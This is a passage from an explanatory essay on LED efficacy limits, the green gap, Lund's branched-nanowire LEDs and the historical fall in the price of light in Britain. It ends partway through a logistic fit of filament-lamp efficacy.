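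The figure of 255 is therefore partly a forecast of how well engineers will do, and such forecasts have changed. *Manufacturers Make Steady Progress Towards DOE LED Efficacy Target* (Keeping) gives earlier ceilings of 199 lm/W for phosphor-converted LEDs and 266 for colour-mixed ones. *Lighting Systems based on LEDs* (Zissis and Canale, 2019) puts the phosphor limit at about 265, and *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities* (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) lowers it slightly to 250.

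Laboratory chips have already passed some of these numbers. The American maker Cree reached 231 lm/W in 2011 with a neutral-white chip at 350 milliamperes and room temperature, according to *Cree smashes white LED record* (2011). In 2014 Cree announced 303 lm/W at the same current and 5,150 K. The 2014 result doesn't contradict the 255 lm/W ceiling, because cooler white light involves less Stokes loss and a larger chip at the same current has less droop, but it shows that the ceiling is not a fundamental physical limit.

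The colour-mixed ceiling of 330 lm/W assumes four LEDs, in red, amber, green and blue, with no phosphor and therefore no Stokes loss. If each LED is 80 to 90% efficient and mixing wastes a little light, the source reaches about 80% of 414 lm/W.

### How much room is left

Both ceilings are for LED packages. A complete fixture also loses light to heat, the power supply and the optics, and the 2018 paper sets an efficiency goal of 95% for each, or 86% together. At 86% efficiency, the ceiling for a fixture is 218 lm/W with phosphor and about 283 lm/W with colour mixing.

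The first three rows below use the 2022 report's figures for commercial packages at 35 amperes per square centimetre and 25 °C. The Cree figures come from the International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025), and the last two rows use IEA figures. Headroom is relative to 255 and 330 for packages, and to 218 and 283 for complete products.

| Product | Colour | Lumens per watt | Headroom with phosphors | Headroom with colour mixing |
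|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-white package, 2020 | 3,000–3,500 K | 165 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Cool-white package, 2020 | 5,700 K | 185 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Colour-mixed package, 2020 | 4,000 K | 138 | – | 2.4 |
| Cree package, 2025 | 5,000 K, rendering index 70 | 242 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Cree package, 2025 | 3,000 K, rendering index 90 | 208 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average LED sold | mixed | about 100 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Best products on sale | not stated | 230 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

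The best products already exceed the 218 lm/W goal, so their headroom is below 1. Cooler white light and lower currents make this possible. Samsung's LM301B package, for example, gave 220 lm/W at only 65 milliamperes and 5,000 K, according to LEDinside's *Samsung Achieves 220 Lumens per Watt with New Mid-Power LED Package*.

Ordinary products are much further from the limit. The 2022 report calculates that the best LED packages, power supplies and optics then available would together give 158 lm/W in an office ceiling fixture and 133 lm/W in a household bulb. The products it lists as high performers gave 126 and 81 lm/W. A bulb does worse than a ceiling fixture because it has little room for a heat sink and sells mainly on price.

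Makers often advertise efficacy figures without specifying what they measured. In 2025 the Chinese company EXC Technology advertised a streetlight module with 250.5 lm/W at 5,700 K. LightNOW's *Streetlight Claims 250 Lm/W* notes that this figure could be for the LED chips alone, perhaps measured before they had warmed up. That would put it close to what LED packages had already achieved, whereas a figure that included the lens and power supply would be well above the 218 lm/W goal for a fixture.

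### Signs of slowing

The clearest evidence of slowing comes from LED packages measured under the same conditions each time. The efficacy of warm-white packages rose from about 40 lm/W around 2006 to 137 lm/W in 2016, or 13% a year. It then grew less than 5% a year, reaching 165 lm/W in 2020. In a 2018 paper, Pattison and colleagues forecast 208 lm/W for 2020.

The 2022 report moved the forecast back by about five years, to 210 lm/W in 2025, 231 in 2030 and 241 in 2035. The forecast is a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling, so the slowdown in the later figures is not independent evidence of a plateau.

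At low current, LED packages seem to have improved more in colour rendering than in efficacy. In 2020 the best gave 240 lm/W in cool white and 210 in warm white. The Cree package of 2025 gives 242 and 208, but its warm version has a colour rendering index of 90. According to the 2022 report, raising the index from 80 to 90 typically reduced a phosphor LED's efficacy by 15 to 20%. If the 2020 packages scored 80 and ran at a similar current, makers have removed most of that loss in five years.

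The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance thinks improvement is slowing, based on the European Union's product register, which sorts light sources into seven classes by efficacy. The table shows each class's percentage of the register, with its efficacy range in lumens per watt in brackets.

| Date | A (over 210) | B (185–210) | C (160–185) | D (135–160) | E (110–135) | F (85–110) | G (below 85) |
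|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 8.9 | 23.1 | 43.2 | 19.7 |
| December 2023 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 19.5 |
| December 2024 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 34.6 | 19.6 |
| November 2025 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 12.9 | 23.3 | 34.0 | 19.4 |

The combined share of classes A to C grew from 3.8% to 7.9% in the first 20 months, but only to 10.4% in the next 23. More than half of the products still give less than 110 lm/W, although 98.5% of the list is LEDs. Interpolating within class F gives a median of roughly 102 lm/W in 2022 and 107 lm/W in 2025.

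These shares describe what manufacturers offer and are a poor guide to what LEDs can do. A cheap bulb with an old design counts as much as the most advanced fixture, and a product that hardly sells counts as much as a popular one. Class A also has no upper limit, so a lamp that gave 300 lm/W would count the same as one that gave 211. The register would look much the same whether the best LEDs had stopped improving or manufacturers had kept making cheap lamps.

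### Why progress slowed

Physical limits explain much of the slowdown in the most efficient LEDs. Zissis and Canale wrote in 2019 that innovations in LED chips had become increasingly rare since 2015, and named phosphor conversion as the main remaining constraint. They cite a blue LED from Cree that was already 81% efficient in 2017. A perfect blue chip would be only 1.23 times as efficient, and the Stokes loss in the phosphor would remain.

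Price is a better explanation than physics for why the average LED gives 100 lm/W when others on sale give 230. In 2020 the cheapest mid-power packages cost about $0.60 per thousand lumens and the most efficient about $4, according to the 2022 report. Using the most efficient packages in an 800-lumen bulb would have added at least $2.70 to its cost.

Replacing 130 lm/W packages with 210 lm/W ones in such a bulb would cut its power from about 9.5 W to 5.9 W. At 1,000 hours a year and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this saves 36 cents a year, so the extra cost takes more than seven years to recover. In an office that keeps its lights on for 4,000 hours a year, recovering the cost takes about two years.

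The savings also shrink as lamps improve. Producing 800 lumens takes 53 W at 15 lm/W and 8 W at 100 lm/W, a saving of 45 W. Doubling efficacy to 200 lm/W saves only another 4 W, and raising it to 255 lm/W saves less than 1 W more. The IEA adds that cheap or subsidised electricity weakens the incentive further in some countries.

LED makers have evidently kept improving efficiency where customers would pay for it. Indoor farms can run their lamps for 12 to 18 hours a day, and electricity is a major expense for them. Demand from growers has encouraged makers to improve deep-red LEDs, and two models have now passed 83% wall-plug efficiency. One of them is 6% better than its predecessor.

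The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance also blames cuts in public research. It says that from about 2023 government agencies "declared victory" and sharply reduced their support, most clearly in the US Department of Energy's lighting programme and the European Union's Horizon programme. Companies are poorly placed to fill the gap. Samsung announced in 2024 that it would stop making LED chips for general lighting, and the market research firm TrendForce expected the LED lighting market to shrink by 4.4% in 2025.

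The funding cuts came too late to have started the slowdown, which was visible in LED packages by 2020. They are more likely to affect future progress, because colour mixing depends on materials that are still far from commercial use.

Some effort has also moved from efficacy to light quality. The Alliance quotes Alexander Wunsch, who argues that the most efficient lamps have the worst spectra, with too little infrared and too much blue. Improving light quality does reduce lumen output, but not enough to account for the low average. The warm version of the Cree package, which has better colour, produces only 14% fewer lumens than the cool version.

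The U.S. Department of Energy (2016) answered the argument that LEDs were already "good enough" with five reasons for raising efficacy further, only one of which concerned energy savings. Another was that more efficient LEDs let manufacturers offer better colour, which uses up some of the efficacy gain. Lumens per watt is therefore an incomplete measure of progress, because a manufacturer can improve the LED and leave the lamp's efficacy unchanged.

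### What colour mixing needs

The standard eye-response data show how efficient each coloured LED must be. White light at 3,000 K made from narrow bands at 460, 540 and 610 nm is about 14% blue, 36% green and 51% red by power, and gives 411 lumens per watt of light. Dividing each colour's share by the efficiency of its LED gives the electricity needed for that colour. The table assumes a blue LED that is 80% efficient, close to the best today, and ignores mixing losses.

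| Green efficiency | Red efficiency | Lumens per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 114 |
| 25% | 80% | 184 |
| 80% | 25% | 155 |
| 44% | 80% | 255 |
| 80% | 80% | 329 |

If the red LED is as efficient as the blue one, the green LED has to reach about 44% efficiency before colour mixing exceeds the phosphor ceiling. The red LED's efficiency matters too, because about half the power in warm white light is red. The efficient red LEDs sold to growers don't help much, since they emit deep red light, to which the eye responds weakly. In 2018 Pattison and colleagues gave the ideal red wavelength as 614 nm and the efficiency of LEDs at that wavelength as only about 25%. Their design also includes an amber LED at about 575 nm to improve colour rendering.

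LEDs are less efficient at wavelengths between blue and red, a problem engineers call the green gap. Neither of the two main LED materials works well in this range. Gallium nitride needs more indium to emit green, and the extra indium strains the crystal. The strain creates an electric field that pulls electrons and holes apart, so they take hundreds of nanoseconds to recombine, compared with tens in a blue LED. As a result, they build up in the light-emitting layers and more of them are lost to Auger recombination, so droop begins at a lower current in green LEDs.

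Red LEDs use aluminium gallium indium phosphide instead. Changing its composition to shift the light from red towards amber brings the material close to an indirect band gap and lets electrons escape more easily from the light-emitting layer. Heat makes this worse. At 150 °C such an LED can lose 70% of its light, whereas some white LEDs lose up to 25%.

Green LEDs have improved, mostly at low current. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance reports an efficiency of 19% for a commercial green LED from Cree at 100 amperes per square centimetre. A Chinese team reached 60% in 2025 by treating the light-emitting layers with aluminium, but only at a very low current, and the efficiency fell below 30% at 50 amperes per square centimetre. A lamp could run many of these green chips at low current, as phosphor lamps already do with their own chips, but it would need a much larger area of crystal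 to produce the same light.

Another approach uses crystal faults. V-shaped pits form around dislocations as the crystal grows, and holes can enter the light-emitting layers through the pits' sloping sides. According to Pattison and colleagues' 2022 report, this has greatly reduced the voltage that production green LEDs need. The difficulty is adding pits without creating other faults that waste electrons and holes.

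Results for amber and red are further from what lighting needs. Researchers usually quote external quantum efficiency, the number of photons that leave the device per electron supplied. Semiconductor Today's *InGaN amber nano-LED with 10% external quantum efficiency* (2026) describes a gallium nitride device less than a micrometre wide whose efficiency peaked at 10.1%, at a current density of 12 amperes per square centimetre. Its wavelength shifted from 608 to 572 nm as the current density rose from 1 to 50 amperes per square centimetre, and such a colour change would be a serious fault in a dimmable lamp.

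A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has done better with red gallium nitride, as Photonics Online's *Red microLEDs Developed At UCSB Achieve Record Efficiency Of 20.8%* reports. The devices work at up to 200 °C, and heat resistance is the main reason to use nitride for red light. But 20.8% is still only about a quarter of the efficiency needed to reach the 330 lm/W ceiling.

Other groups are trying perovskites, a family of crystals that emit pure colours. Compound Semiconductor's *Vapour-deposited perovskite LEDs reach 21.9% efficiency* describes a device from a team in Seoul and Cambridge, and Emory News' *A lightbulb moment* (2026) reports another improvement, published in *Nature*. The Seoul and Cambridge device, like the amber one, is meant for displays. Displays need tiny pixels and pure colours, so success there would not guarantee a cheap lamp that lasts 50,000 hours.

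### Lund University's branched nanowires

In September 2026 Lund University announced an LED design that could offer "significantly higher efficiency" than current technology. The design is meant to reduce the amount of light trapped inside the crystal. Andersson (2026), in *A new type of LED light could bring significant efficiency gains*, says only about 4% of the light escapes from conventional LED materials without surface treatment. The Lund device produces its light in branches thinner than the light's wavelength, which in theory makes them too thin to trap it.

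The branches grow from the sides of upright central wires of gallium indium phosphide. Current flows through each central wire, and electrons and holes diffuse from it into the branches, which have a smaller band gap. Zhao, Adham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-driven light emission in branched GaInP nanowire LEDs*, gave the central wires an indirect band gap so that they would emit little light.

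The team compared this device with one whose central wires had a direct band gap, in which both the wires and the branches glowed. In the new device, at room temperature, only the branches emitted noticeable light until the voltage exceeded about 12 volts. Since the central wires were dark, the branches could not have been re-emitting light absorbed from them, so the electrons and holes must have reached the branches directly.

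This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not demonstrate an efficient lamp. The branches emitted at about 810 nm, in the near infrared, where a watt of light gives practically no lumens. The new device also needed a high voltage and gave less total light than the direct-gap version, because its central wires conduct poorly. Andersson acknowledges that the technology is still far less efficient than commercial LEDs.

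Perfect light extraction would also raise the efficacy of the best existing chips by only about 11%, because about 90% of the light already gets out. The more plausible benefit is lower cost, if the branches made surface treatment unnecessary.

This material does not close the green gap either. Zhao and colleagues give 624 nm, which is red, as the shortest wavelength at which gallium indium phosphide keeps a direct band gap. An earlier Lund paper, *Direct band gap white light emission from charge carrier diffusion*, reports white light from a similar structure, with a colour that depends on the semiconductor's composition. Branches of another material might therefore emit green or amber, but they would have to do so efficiently to close the gap.

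### From the lamp to the eye

Luminous efficacy counts all the light that leaves a lamp, whether or not anyone sees it. Pattison and colleagues reported in 2022 that well under 1% of a fixture's light reaches an occupant's eye, and cited an estimate of one photon in a million for some indoor spaces. If the job of lighting is to let people see, doubling that share would save as much energy as doubling the lamp's efficacy.

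Most of this loss comes from geometry. A matt surface scatters light in all directions, and a pupil 3 mm across catches very little of it. Each pupil receives about one in 1.8 million of the photons reflected from a white wall 2 m away, and about one in 70,000 of those reflected from a page 40 cm away. Lighting that depends on reflection from ordinary surfaces can never deliver a large share of its photons to an eye.

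Even so, better aim could save more than a better source. Lighting only the page would deliver about 25 times as large a share as lighting only the distant wall, whereas an ideal white source would have 2.5 times the efficacy of the 165 lm/W package. The practical gain from aiming is much smaller than 25 because few people would want to read in an otherwise dark room. Its size depends on how bright people want the rest of the room to be, which cannot be determined from physics.

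Street lighting has already made this kind of gain. According to the 2022 report, LED streetlights can provide the required light levels with about half the total light of older ones because they spread it more evenly and put more of it on the road. Most high-pressure sodium fixtures also send about 2% of their light straight upwards, where it only brightens the sky. Comparing lamps by lumens per watt leaves out the saving from better aim, which multiplies the saving from higher efficacy.

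Aiming an LED's light more precisely sometimes lowers its efficacy. A narrow beam needs a small, bright source, which has a higher current density and so more droop. A manufacturer who maximises lumens per watt may therefore choose a large source that wastes more light around its target.

Controls can also save energy. The IEA describes occupancy and daylight sensors as mature and cost-effective, especially outside homes, although incompatible smart-lighting systems can limit the benefit. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance lists smart street lighting projects that cut energy use by 60% in Sheffield and 63% in Los Angeles. Those figures probably include savings from the switch to LEDs, so they don't isolate the effect of the controls.

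Screens avoid the scattering problem by sending light towards the viewer, but in most high-performance displays only 5 to 10% of the light produced gets through the polarisers, colour filters and other layers. Even with efficient LEDs, their overall efficacy is rarely above 10 lm/W, less than that of a household incandescent bulb.

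## What does the long-run price of light show?

After adjusting for inflation, the same amount of light cost about 3,900 times as much in Britain in 1800 as in 2000. Better lamps caused most of the fall in price, but energy also got cheaper, and after 1950 this may have mattered as much as the lamps did. The price of light covers every lamp and fuel that people bought, so the record continues when people switch to a new method of lighting, whereas the efficacy of a single lamp type eventually levels off. But the price also depends on taxes and fuel costs, so it is weaker evidence about technical limits than it looks.

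### Why price the light?

Statisticians usually measure inflation by following the price of the same item from year to year, which is difficult when people switch to a different item. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travel from Lisbon to Luanda, first by ship and later by plane. If a flight costs twice as much as the voyage but travellers still prefer it, it makes little sense to record that the price of the journey has doubled.

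Fuel price indexes would also misstate the price of light in Britain around 1930, when homes were rapidly changing from gas to electricity. *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* (Fouquet, 2011) reports that electricity then cost five times as much as gas per unit of energy, but electric lamps were ten times as efficient. A household that switched therefore paid half as much for the same amount of light. An index of its lighting fuel prices would show a fivefold increase, and an index that joined the electricity series to the gas series at the changeover would show no change.

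Pricing the light itself avoids the problem. The usual unit is a million lumen-hours, where a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A 100 W incandescent bulb produces that much in about 26 days of continuous use.

### From a wood fire to 1992

The best-known series is by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* He chose lighting because he considered illumination the same service whatever produced it. For each period, he divided the price of the lamp's fuel by the lamp's efficacy to get the price of light, then divided that by the hourly wage to get the hours of work needed to buy it.

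Nordhaus measured the oldest light sources himself. By the BBC's account, he burned 9 kg of wood and recorded the firelight with a Minolta light meter until the fire went out three hours later. He then bought a Roman oil lamp, fitted a wick and filled it with sesame oil. An eggcupful of oil burned all day and gave a steadier, brighter light than the wood. Kestenbaum and Goldstein of the American broadcaster NPR say that he combined the lamp measurements with economic data from ancient Babylon, where a day's wages bought about ten minutes of light for a room.

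Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists his efficacy figures, rounded here:

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.0024 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.060 |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament lamp, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament lamp, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68.3 |

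The unrounded figure for 1990 is exactly what a 60 W bulb with 850 lumens would give, so it probably describes one ordinary product.

Producing 1,000 lumen-hours of light took 58 hours of work in the Palaeolithic, mostly spent gathering wood. Earning the same amount of light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. Part of the 45,000-fold fall between 1800 and 1992 comes from higher wages.

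Nordhaus compared his price of light with a conventional index of light prices and found that conventional indexes had overstated price growth by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, or 3.6 to 3.9% a year. He argued that if statisticians had made similar errors with other goods, real wages had grown much faster than the official figures showed.

Lighting is an extreme case. Fouquet made the same comparison for the main uses of energy in Britain between 1700 and 2000. For each use, the price of the service fell further than the price of the energy, which supports Nordhaus's general point. But for heating, power and transport, the two falls differed by a factor of about 1.3 to 7. For lighting, they differed by a factor of nearly 650, as energy became 9 times cheaper and light 5,830 times cheaper.

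The last figure in Nordhaus's series also depends heavily on the choice of lamp. The BBC calculates that 60 hours of work bought ten years of continuous light from a modern-sized bulb in 1990, and 52 years a couple of years later. Electricity prices and wages changed far less than that. Nearly all of the increase comes from replacing the filament bulb in the calculation with a compact fluorescent lamp, although many homes were still using filament bulbs.

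### The British series

*Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005) instead priced light from the average mix of lamps in use. Fouquet and Pearson took fuel prices from sources such as the accounts of schools, colleges, hospitals and government departments, some of which go back many centuries. They relied on Nordhaus for lamp efficacies, weighted the lamps by their estimated market shares, and converted all prices to year-2000 money.

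The table combines their figures with the market shares in Our World in Data's *From candles to electrons*, which start in 1700.

| Year | Main source of light | Energy price (pence per kWh) | Efficacy (lm/W) | Price (£ per million lumen-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | Tallow candles and fires | 38 | 0.019 | 19,875 |
| 1500 | Tallow candles and fires | 26 | 0.022 | 11,140 |
| 1700 | Candles, over 90% | 38 | 0.027 | 13,050 |
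| 1750 | Candles | 40 | 0.029 | 13,690 |
| 1800 | Candles, about 10% whale oil | 25 | 0.036 | 6,630 |
| 1850 | Gas, 78% | 20 | 0.19 | 1,175 |
| 1900 | Gas, 82%; kerosene, 15% | 6 | 0.50 | 276 |
| 1950 | Electricity, nearly 100% | 10 | 11.6 | 10 |
| 2000 | Electricity, nearly 100% | 4 | 25 | 1.7 |

A newer version of the series, using data from Fouquet's *A historical perspective on energy innovation* (2026), runs to 2023. Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* puts the price at about £34,000 in the early fourteenth century and £2.15 in 2023, a 16,000-fold fall. This version uses a different inflation index and five-year averages, so its prices don't match the older ones exactly.

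### The price formula

The energy needed for a lumen-hour costs

energy cost = price of energy / efficacy

At 25 lm/W, a kilowatt-hour produces 25,000 lumen-hours, so a million lumen-hours take 40 kWh. At 4p per kWh, that costs £1.60, close to the £1.70 in the table. This calculation comes within 15% of Fouquet and Pearson's price in every row except 1900, where it gives £120 instead of £276.

The efficacy for 1900 is probably too high. *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) uses a later version of the British data, and its figure for 1900 converts to 0.24 lm/W. This efficacy gives a price of £250, the same as in Fouquet's 2011 paper, so the calculations below use 0.24 lm/W.

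A buyer also has to pay for the lamp:

price of light = price of energy / efficacy + price of lamp / (lumens × hours of life)

Tsao and colleagues give the example of a 30 W compact fluorescent lamp from early 2008. It cost $3, replaced a 100 W incandescent bulb and used $19 of electricity over 8,000 hours, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it gave 1,600 lumens, a million lumen-hours cost $1.50 for electricity and 23 cents for the lamp. The same light from a 50-cent incandescent bulb that lasted 1,000 hours would have cost $5 for electricity and 31 cents for the bulb. The fluorescent lamp was six times as expensive to buy but cheaper per lumen-hour, even without counting electricity.

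Tsao and colleagues calculate their price of light by starting with the energy cost, then adding about a sixth of that cost for lamps and roughly the same amount for fixtures, though they admit that the fixture figure is an assumption. Energy then makes up three-quarters of the total. If that share stays constant, the ratio between two years' prices is the same as the ratio between their energy costs.

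The share probably wasn't constant. Fouquet notes that poorer Victorian households used kerosene because an oil lamp cost much less than installing gas pipes. For them, the energy cost of gaslight would have been a poor guide to its full price.

### 1800 to 1950

The price of light fell from £6,630 to £10, or 663-fold. The price of energy for lighting fell by a factor of 2.5, and average efficacy rose 322-fold. Multiplying these gives 805 rather than 663 because the published figures are rounded averages. On a logarithmic scale, higher efficacy accounts for 86% of the fall and cheaper energy for 14%.

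This division does not separate out the effect of changing fuels, which raised both efficacy and the price of energy. When British users began to switch from candles to gas in the 1820s, gas cost about 1.5 times as much as tallow per unit of energy, but gas lamps were twice as efficient. In 1930 electricity cost five times as much as gas, and electric lamps were ten times as efficient. Together, the two switches raised efficacy 20-fold and the price of energy 7.5-fold. Removing them from the totals leaves the changes that happened while people used the same fuel.

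| Cause | Efficacy | Energy price | Fall in the price of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lamps for the same fuel | up 16-fold | – | 16-fold |
| Cheaper energy of the same kind | – | down 19-fold | 19-fold |
| Changes of fuel | up 20-fold | up 7.5-fold | 2.7-fold |
| All causes | up 322-fold | down 2.5-fold | 805-fold |

Better lamps and cheaper energy each account for a little over 40% of the fall in the price of light, and changes of fuel for about 15%. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* attributes the rise in efficacy more to switching fuels than to improvements within each fuel. The table supports this, but only by a narrow margin. Much of the efficacy gained by switching did not lower the price buyers paid for light, because the new fuels cost much more per unit of energy.

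The 15% depends on when people switched. Those who waited until 1850 to give up candles saved far more than those who did so in the 1820s, because by then gas cost half as much as tallow per unit of energy and gas lamps had improved. Dating the switch to 1850 would move part of the gain from the first two rows to the third. The calculation also leaves out kerosene.

In 1900 electricity cost about 25 times as much as gas and electric lamps were only seven times as efficient, so electric light was about 3.6 times as expensive as gaslight. Thirty years later it was half the price of gaslight. Lamp makers and power companies had to improve electric light while it was still more expensive, before most households had a reason to adopt it. One improvement was the change from carbon to tungsten filaments. Electricity also became cheaper very quickly, both in Britain and in the United States. Power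 Magazine, citing *The Economist*, reports that American prices fell by an average of 6% a year in real terms between 1890 and 1920, or 84% in total.

### 1950 to 2000

In the next half-century the price of light fell from £10 to £1.70, or 5.9-fold. Electricity supplied nearly all the light throughout, so there was no change of fuel to account for. The price of electricity fell 2.5-fold, from 10p to 4p per kilowatt-hour, and average efficacy rose 2.2-fold, from 11.6 to 25 lm/W. On these figures, cheaper electricity accounts for 54% of the fall and more efficient lamps for 46%.

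Tsao and colleagues think 25 lm/W is too low for 2000 because it seems to give too much weight to incandescent bulbs, so they use 54 lm/W instead. Efficacy then rises 4.7-fold, the price of light falls nearly 12-fold, and lamps account for 63% of the fall. But 54 lm/W is a 2005 average for the OECD's European members, so it isn't a British measurement either. Whether lamps or electricity contributed more to the fall in price depends on which figure is used.

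With either figure, most of the gain came from changing the type of lamp. The ordinary household bulb was already near the maximum efficacy for a tungsten filament that lasts 1,000 hours, so for the average to reach 25 lm/W, a good deal of the light had to come from fluorescent tubes and other discharge lamps.

### Cheaper light from the same bulb

Light also got cheaper for people who never bought a fluorescent lamp, because the price of electricity fell. British households paid 2.87p per kilowatt-hour in 1950 and 1.88p in 1973, both in 1977 prices, according to government figures in Hansard (1978). With a bulb of 14.5 lm/W in both years, the electricity for a million lumen-hours would have cost £1.98 in 1950 and £1.30 in 1973, a third less.

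The change is much larger when measured in hours of work. According to the BBC, 60 hours of work paid for just over five months of continuous light from tungsten bulbs in 1920 and ten years of it in 1990, a more than 20-fold increase. Meanwhile, the efficacy of filament lamps rose only from about 10 to 14 lm/W, or 1.4-fold. The remaining gain, around 16-fold, came mainly from cheaper electricity and higher wages, so the affordability of light alone would not show that lamps had almost stopped improving.

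### Changes of slope

Comparing the half-centuries shows where progress sped up.

| Period | Fall in the price of light | Fall in energy price | Rise in efficacy | Average fall in the price of light per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1800 | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4% |
| 1800–1850 | 5.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 5.3-fold | 3.4% |
| 1850–1900 | 4.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 2.9% |
| 1900–1950 | 28-fold | 1.7-fold rise | 48-fold | 6.4% |
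| 1950–2000 | 5.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.5% |

The price of light fell more than twice as fast per year when gas replaced candles, and the yearly rate of decline more than doubled again when electricity replaced gas. During the switch to electricity, light became 28 times cheaper even though the average price of lighting energy rose. On a chart with a logarithmic price axis, the line becomes steeper at each switch.

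The bends come late, however. Electric lamps were on sale in the 1880s, but gas and kerosene still supplied 97% of Britain's light in 1900, and the rapid switch to electricity came around 1930. A new method affects the average price when many people use it, which may be decades after engineers have shown that it works.

The price of light can fall faster without a new method of lighting. Between 1300 and 1500 it fell by 44%, mainly because tallow became cheaper. When fluorescent lamps spread after 1950, the price fell more slowly than before, because the gain from replacing filament bulbs was much smaller than the gain from replacing gas.

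### What a price can't show

A fall in the price of light is not evidence that a lamp can become more efficient, because cheaper electricity also lowers the price. Physics limits a lamp's efficacy but sets no minimum price for electricity. At 4p per kilowatt-hour, an ideal white lamp of 414 lm/W would use about 10p of electricity per million lumen-hours. If electricity fell to 2p, that cost would halve with no change in the lamp. Light from a 15 lm/W filament could also keep getting cheaper for as long as electricity did.

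Taxes can raise the price of light. At the beginning of the eighteenth century Parliament taxed candles to pay for a war, at four pence a pound for wax and a halfpenny for tallow. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the tax added about £1,000 per million lumen-hours, or 10% of the price. They link it to a rise of nearly 50% in the ten-year average price between 1700 and the mid-1740s, although a 10% tax can hardly explain all of that. By their figures, average efficacy rose slightly over roughly the same period, from 0.027 lm/W in 1700 to 0.029 lm/W in 1750.

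Averaging over different lamps also hides technical limits. Suppose half of a country's light comes from filament bulbs at 15 lm/W and half from fluorescent tubes at 90 lm/W. The bulbs use six times as much electricity for the same light, so the country averages only 26 lm/W. That average is almost no guide to the limit of either lamp, and it could double without any technical progress if people replaced enough bulbs with tubes.

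### Does demand for light have a limit?

As light became cheaper, people used far more of it. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, estimate that the average person in Britain used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800. Tsao and colleagues found that, across countries and periods from 1700 to 2006, spending on light stayed fairly constant at about 0.7% of national income. If that share stays constant, halving the price of light doubles the amount people use.

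This pattern showed signs of weakening in Britain by 2000. Fouquet and Pearson calculate that light use per person would have risen 24-fold between 1950 and 2000 if it had kept pace with incomes and prices, but it rose only about fivefold. They suggest that demand may be approaching saturation. Tsao and colleagues use a higher efficacy for 2000, which means more light from the same electricity and raises the increase to about ninefold. Even so, their rule predicts 102 million lumen-hours per person for that year, while they estimate actual use at 46 million. For the United States in 2001, the prediction and the estimate nearly agree, at 144 and 136 million. Britain alone is weak evidence for a general limit on how much light people want.

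### How good are the data?

The early figures are rough. Many of the medieval and early modern prices come from a few institutions in the south of England, and some are interpolations between known years. Fouquet and Pearson advise readers to rely on orders of magnitude rather than on the figures for individual years.

Revisions show roughly how uncertain the series is. The 2005 paper gives a price of £10 for 1950, but Fouquet's 2011 paper gives £15, which would reduce the fall from 1800 to 1950 from 663-fold to about 440-fold. For the early fourteenth century, the newest version is about 70% higher than the 2005 figure for 1300. These changes are small compared with a fall of several thousandfold, but they matter more for 1950 to 2000, when the price fell only about sixfold.

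The British series is not an independent check on Nordhaus, because it uses his lamp efficacies. An error in his figure for tallow candles or gas lamps would affect both series. They use different fuel prices and weight the lamps differently, so the British series is a better test of those parts of his work.

A deeper objection is that a lumen-hour of candlelight isn't the same product as a lumen-hour of electric light. Tallow candles smoked and stank, and any flame could set fire to the house. Theatres, restaurants and luxury homes bought electric light around 1900, when it was several times as expensive as gaslight, so they evidently valued something besides lumens. This suggests the series understates how much lighting has improved. The wood fire biases the series in the opposite direction. It also cooked food and kept people warm, so counting all 58 hours of work toward its light overstates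 how much work prehistoric light took.

The older series also end too early to cover LED lighting. Nordhaus's series ends in 1992 and Fouquet and Pearson's ends in 2000, before white LEDs were good or cheap enough for general use. The new version covers the years when LEDs took over, but its price for 2023, £2.15, is no lower than the £1.70 and £2 that the older papers give for 2000.

Warm-white LED packages became about four times as efficient between 2006 and 2020, although British lighting would seem to have made no progress after 2000 if judged by price alone. If all of Britain's lamps had been average new LEDs of 100 lm/W and the £2.15 had paid only for energy, electricity would have cost 21.5p per kilowatt-hour in 2000 money, more than five times the older series' figure for that year. More expensive electricity and old lamps still in use could each account for part of the gap. Our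 World in Data's *The price for lighting in the United Kingdom* (2026) also lists equipment among the costs behind the price, whereas the older figures match the cost of energy alone. The chart of average efficacy in *Light at Night* ends in 2000, so it can't be used to separate these causes.

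## How can a method's limit be told from a limit of the job itself?

Telling a lamp's limit from a limit of the job itself takes evidence from the physics of the lamp, the physics of the job, and other existing ways of making light. An efficacy curve cannot show which limit a lamp is approaching, because it covers only one type of lamp. In 1960, the evidence would have shown that efficacy could rise well above that of both the filament bulb and the fluorescent tube. It would not have shown that the next large gain would come from a semiconductor, or that it would take about fifty years.

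### A logistic curve through the filament record

Fitting a logistic curve means choosing its ceiling, steepness and midpoint. A least-squares fit picks the three values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For five of the best ordinary filament lamps between 1883 and 1935, it gives

P(t) = 16.3 / (1 + e^(−0.092(t − 1906)))

| Year | Filament lamp | Actual lm/W | Fitted lm/W |
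|---|---|---|---|
| 1883 | Carbon | 2.6 | 1.8 |
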